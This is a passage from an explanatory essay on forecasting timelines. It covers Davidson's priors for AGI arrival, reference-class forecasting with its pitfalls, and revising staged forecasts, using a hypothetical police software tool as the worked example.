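| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

Past failure to build AGI lowers a forecast mainly if the forecaster started out optimistic. It cuts an initial yearly chance of 1/10 to about a seventh of that value, but hardly changes one of 1/1,000. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that AGI must be very unlikely soon because people have tried for so long. A forecaster can put the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% only if they believed from the outset that it would probably take hundreds of years or more.

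If you aren't sure which starting figure is right, you can shift trust between them, as the police chief did with Amir and Beth. If you began with equal trust in 1/10 and 1/100, you would have 17% trust in 1/10 and 83% in 1/100 after the 64 failures.

Davidson's preferred figure was 1/300. He based it partly on 11 other ambitious technologies, which had taken a median of 75 years. Counting calendar years alone gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. But research effort was growing quickly, so each recent year included as much research as several early ones. Counting researchers' time instead gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left before 2036.

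One objection is that the starting figure is a guess, and the table shows how much depends on it. A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong went further and called the method useless, because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial". The basic model also makes success more likely in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd. Davidson tested a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of success starts very low and then climbs, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the basic model's. That is close enough for a rough estimate, but not for choosing between 4% and 8%.

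The most serious objection is that the method ignores how close researchers have come. Davidson acknowledges this, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low. The person in isolation would have heard "not yet" again and would know nothing about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson recommends extrapolating progress wherever it is measurable, as engineers did with the number of transistors on a chip. His method is best used for a starting estimate, before the forecaster looks at any test results.

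He also warns against expecting a wait to last as long again as it already has. That rule ignores what forecasters usually know about how long comparable technologies took. Applied to a month-old building, it would predict demolition in another month, even though we know that buildings usually last much longer.

### How long did similar projects take?

A forecaster can look up comparable cases for a single police system as well as for a whole field. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the standard method, reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out the spread of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in that spread, without trying to predict which particular things will go wrong.

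Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, learned the value of this from a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had already known how similar teams had done but hadn't thought of it while making his own estimate.

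Suppose a forecaster finds ten police systems like the one she is studying. Eight of them took 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 times as long as planned, and two never arrived. The median of all ten is 1.6, so she forecasts 6.4 years for a system planned to take four, with a 20% chance that it never arrives. If she leaves out the two failures, the median drops to 1.4 and the forecast date moves almost a year earlier. This is an easy mistake because police forces don't usually publicise systems they abandoned.

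Flyvbjerg recommends moving the best guess towards the group's average and widening the range towards the group's range. The forecaster needn't go all the way to 6.4 years if she has good evidence that her project is unlike the others, but most people think that about their own projects.

The method has a decent record in construction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found generally favourable results, including better cost forecasts for public buildings in Turkey. But the method had little to offer Iceland's road builders, whose forecasts were already fairly accurate. It also didn't improve the estimates for a large Danish public project, and the researcher who followed the project blamed the politics around those estimates. Sponsors can also cheat by submitting a low first estimate when they know someone will raise it later.

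For AI, the hard part is choosing the group of past cases. In 2020, a forecaster who compared live facial recognition with crime-prediction software would have expected British police to give up facial recognition, while one who compared it with American body cameras would have expected nearly every force to have it within a decade or so. Narrowing the group makes the cases more alike but may leave only three. Flyvbjerg admits that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Famous AI forecasts are a poor group because people who expect long waits seldom publish dates.

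Past projects can help a forecaster allow for surprises, although critics also object that they reveal only known risks. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, points out that past projects had surprises too, so their final results include the effects of risks that nobody had identified. This works as long as the new surprises are about as bad as the old ones, but ten years of police software purchases include no case in which the product became several times more capable during the bidding.

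### A police tool in stages

A forecaster can know how late similar projects were without knowing which part of a project was late. Suppose a company forecasts that a police tool will be in routine use in four years, allowing one year for development and three for trials, purchase and legal approval. Development then takes six months, but the later steps take six years.

| Stage | Forecast | Pace of progress | Actual time |
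|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1 year | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Trials | 1 year | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Purchase | 1 year | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Legal approval | 1 year | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Total | 4 years | 0.6 | 6.5 years |

The tool arrives after 6.5 years, 2.5 years late. But the company had a working product after six months, half a year ahead of schedule. An investor who assumed that the other stages would also take half the planned time would have expected the tool in police cars after two years.

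The overall pace of 0.6 is just as misleading for the next product. Suppose the forecast for that product is three years of development and one year of adoption, again four in total. Applying 0.6 to the whole gives 6.5 years. But if development again runs twice as fast as forecast and adoption half as fast, development will take 1.5 years and adoption 2, for a total of 3.5. A single correction makes sense only when the same thing limits every stage, as the AI Futures Project more or less assumed when it lengthened the timeline of AI 2027.

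The forecaster can revise the date after 2.5 years, when the trials have ended and taken two years instead of one. If the force was short of staff, the shortage will probably slow the purchase and the legal review as well, and four more years is a fair estimate, or 6.5 in total. If a supplier delivered the cameras late, the last two stages may still take one year each, and the tool would arrive after 4.5 years in total. Asking the project manager why the trials were slow is more useful here than any formula.

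A forecaster should account for a possible refusal separately. If there is a 20% chance that the lawyers will never approve the tool, the median date is the date by which they have approved it in 62.5% of the cases where they ever do, rather than half, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. If the chance of refusal is above 50%, there is no median date, and the forecaster should say that approval will probably never come.

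### Rules for revising a date

A forecaster should revise the forecast for each stage separately. Fast development is a reason to shorten the forecast for the next piece of development, but it is only weak evidence of how quickly a court or a budget committee will act. Similarly, if a tool arrives on time and crime doesn't fall, the forecaster should revise her estimate of the tool's effect, not of how quickly police forces buy software.

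A forecaster should record the direction, size and stage of every error. If her dates were half a year too late for development and three years too early for adoption, those details let her correct each one, which a record of "two misses" would not. It is best to wait to revise dates until every forecast in a batch can be graded, since the first to fail are those that were too early. Ten tools delayed by the same court ruling should count as one error.

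After a miss, a forecaster should widen her range before moving its middle. Suppose she expected a tool's adoption to take three years, with an 80% chance that it would take between two and four and a half, and it took six. One late result is weak evidence that she tends to forecast too early, because even a perfectly balanced forecaster is too early half the time. But a result so far outside the range suggests that the range was too narrow. For the next tool, she might keep the middle close to three years and stretch the range to between one and a half and six. If five independent forecasts in a row turn out too early, she should move the middle as well, because a balanced forecaster would have such a run only once in 32 times. If she knows the cause of a delay, she can move the date without waiting for more misses, for example by two years when a court postpones a hearing by two years.

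A forecaster should not correct for the same miss twice. The 6.5-year estimate for the police tool already includes delays from trials, purchasing and lawyers. If she multiplies it by 1.6 because similar systems took 1.6 times as long as planned, she gets 10.4 years, but those systems were late for the same reasons. Cantarelli and colleagues quote a critic who called this kind of padding in construction budgets a "contingency on a contingency". They also describe a better method, which is to start with an estimate based on similar projects and adjust it using evidence from the project itself. Here the estimate from similar projects is 6.4 years and the estimate from the stages is 6.5, so no adjustment is needed.

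An even easier mistake is to adjust twice for the years that passed without the software. Ruling out the years through 2028 had already moved the median from 2031 to 2033, so adding two more years because "AI is always late" would count the same miss again.
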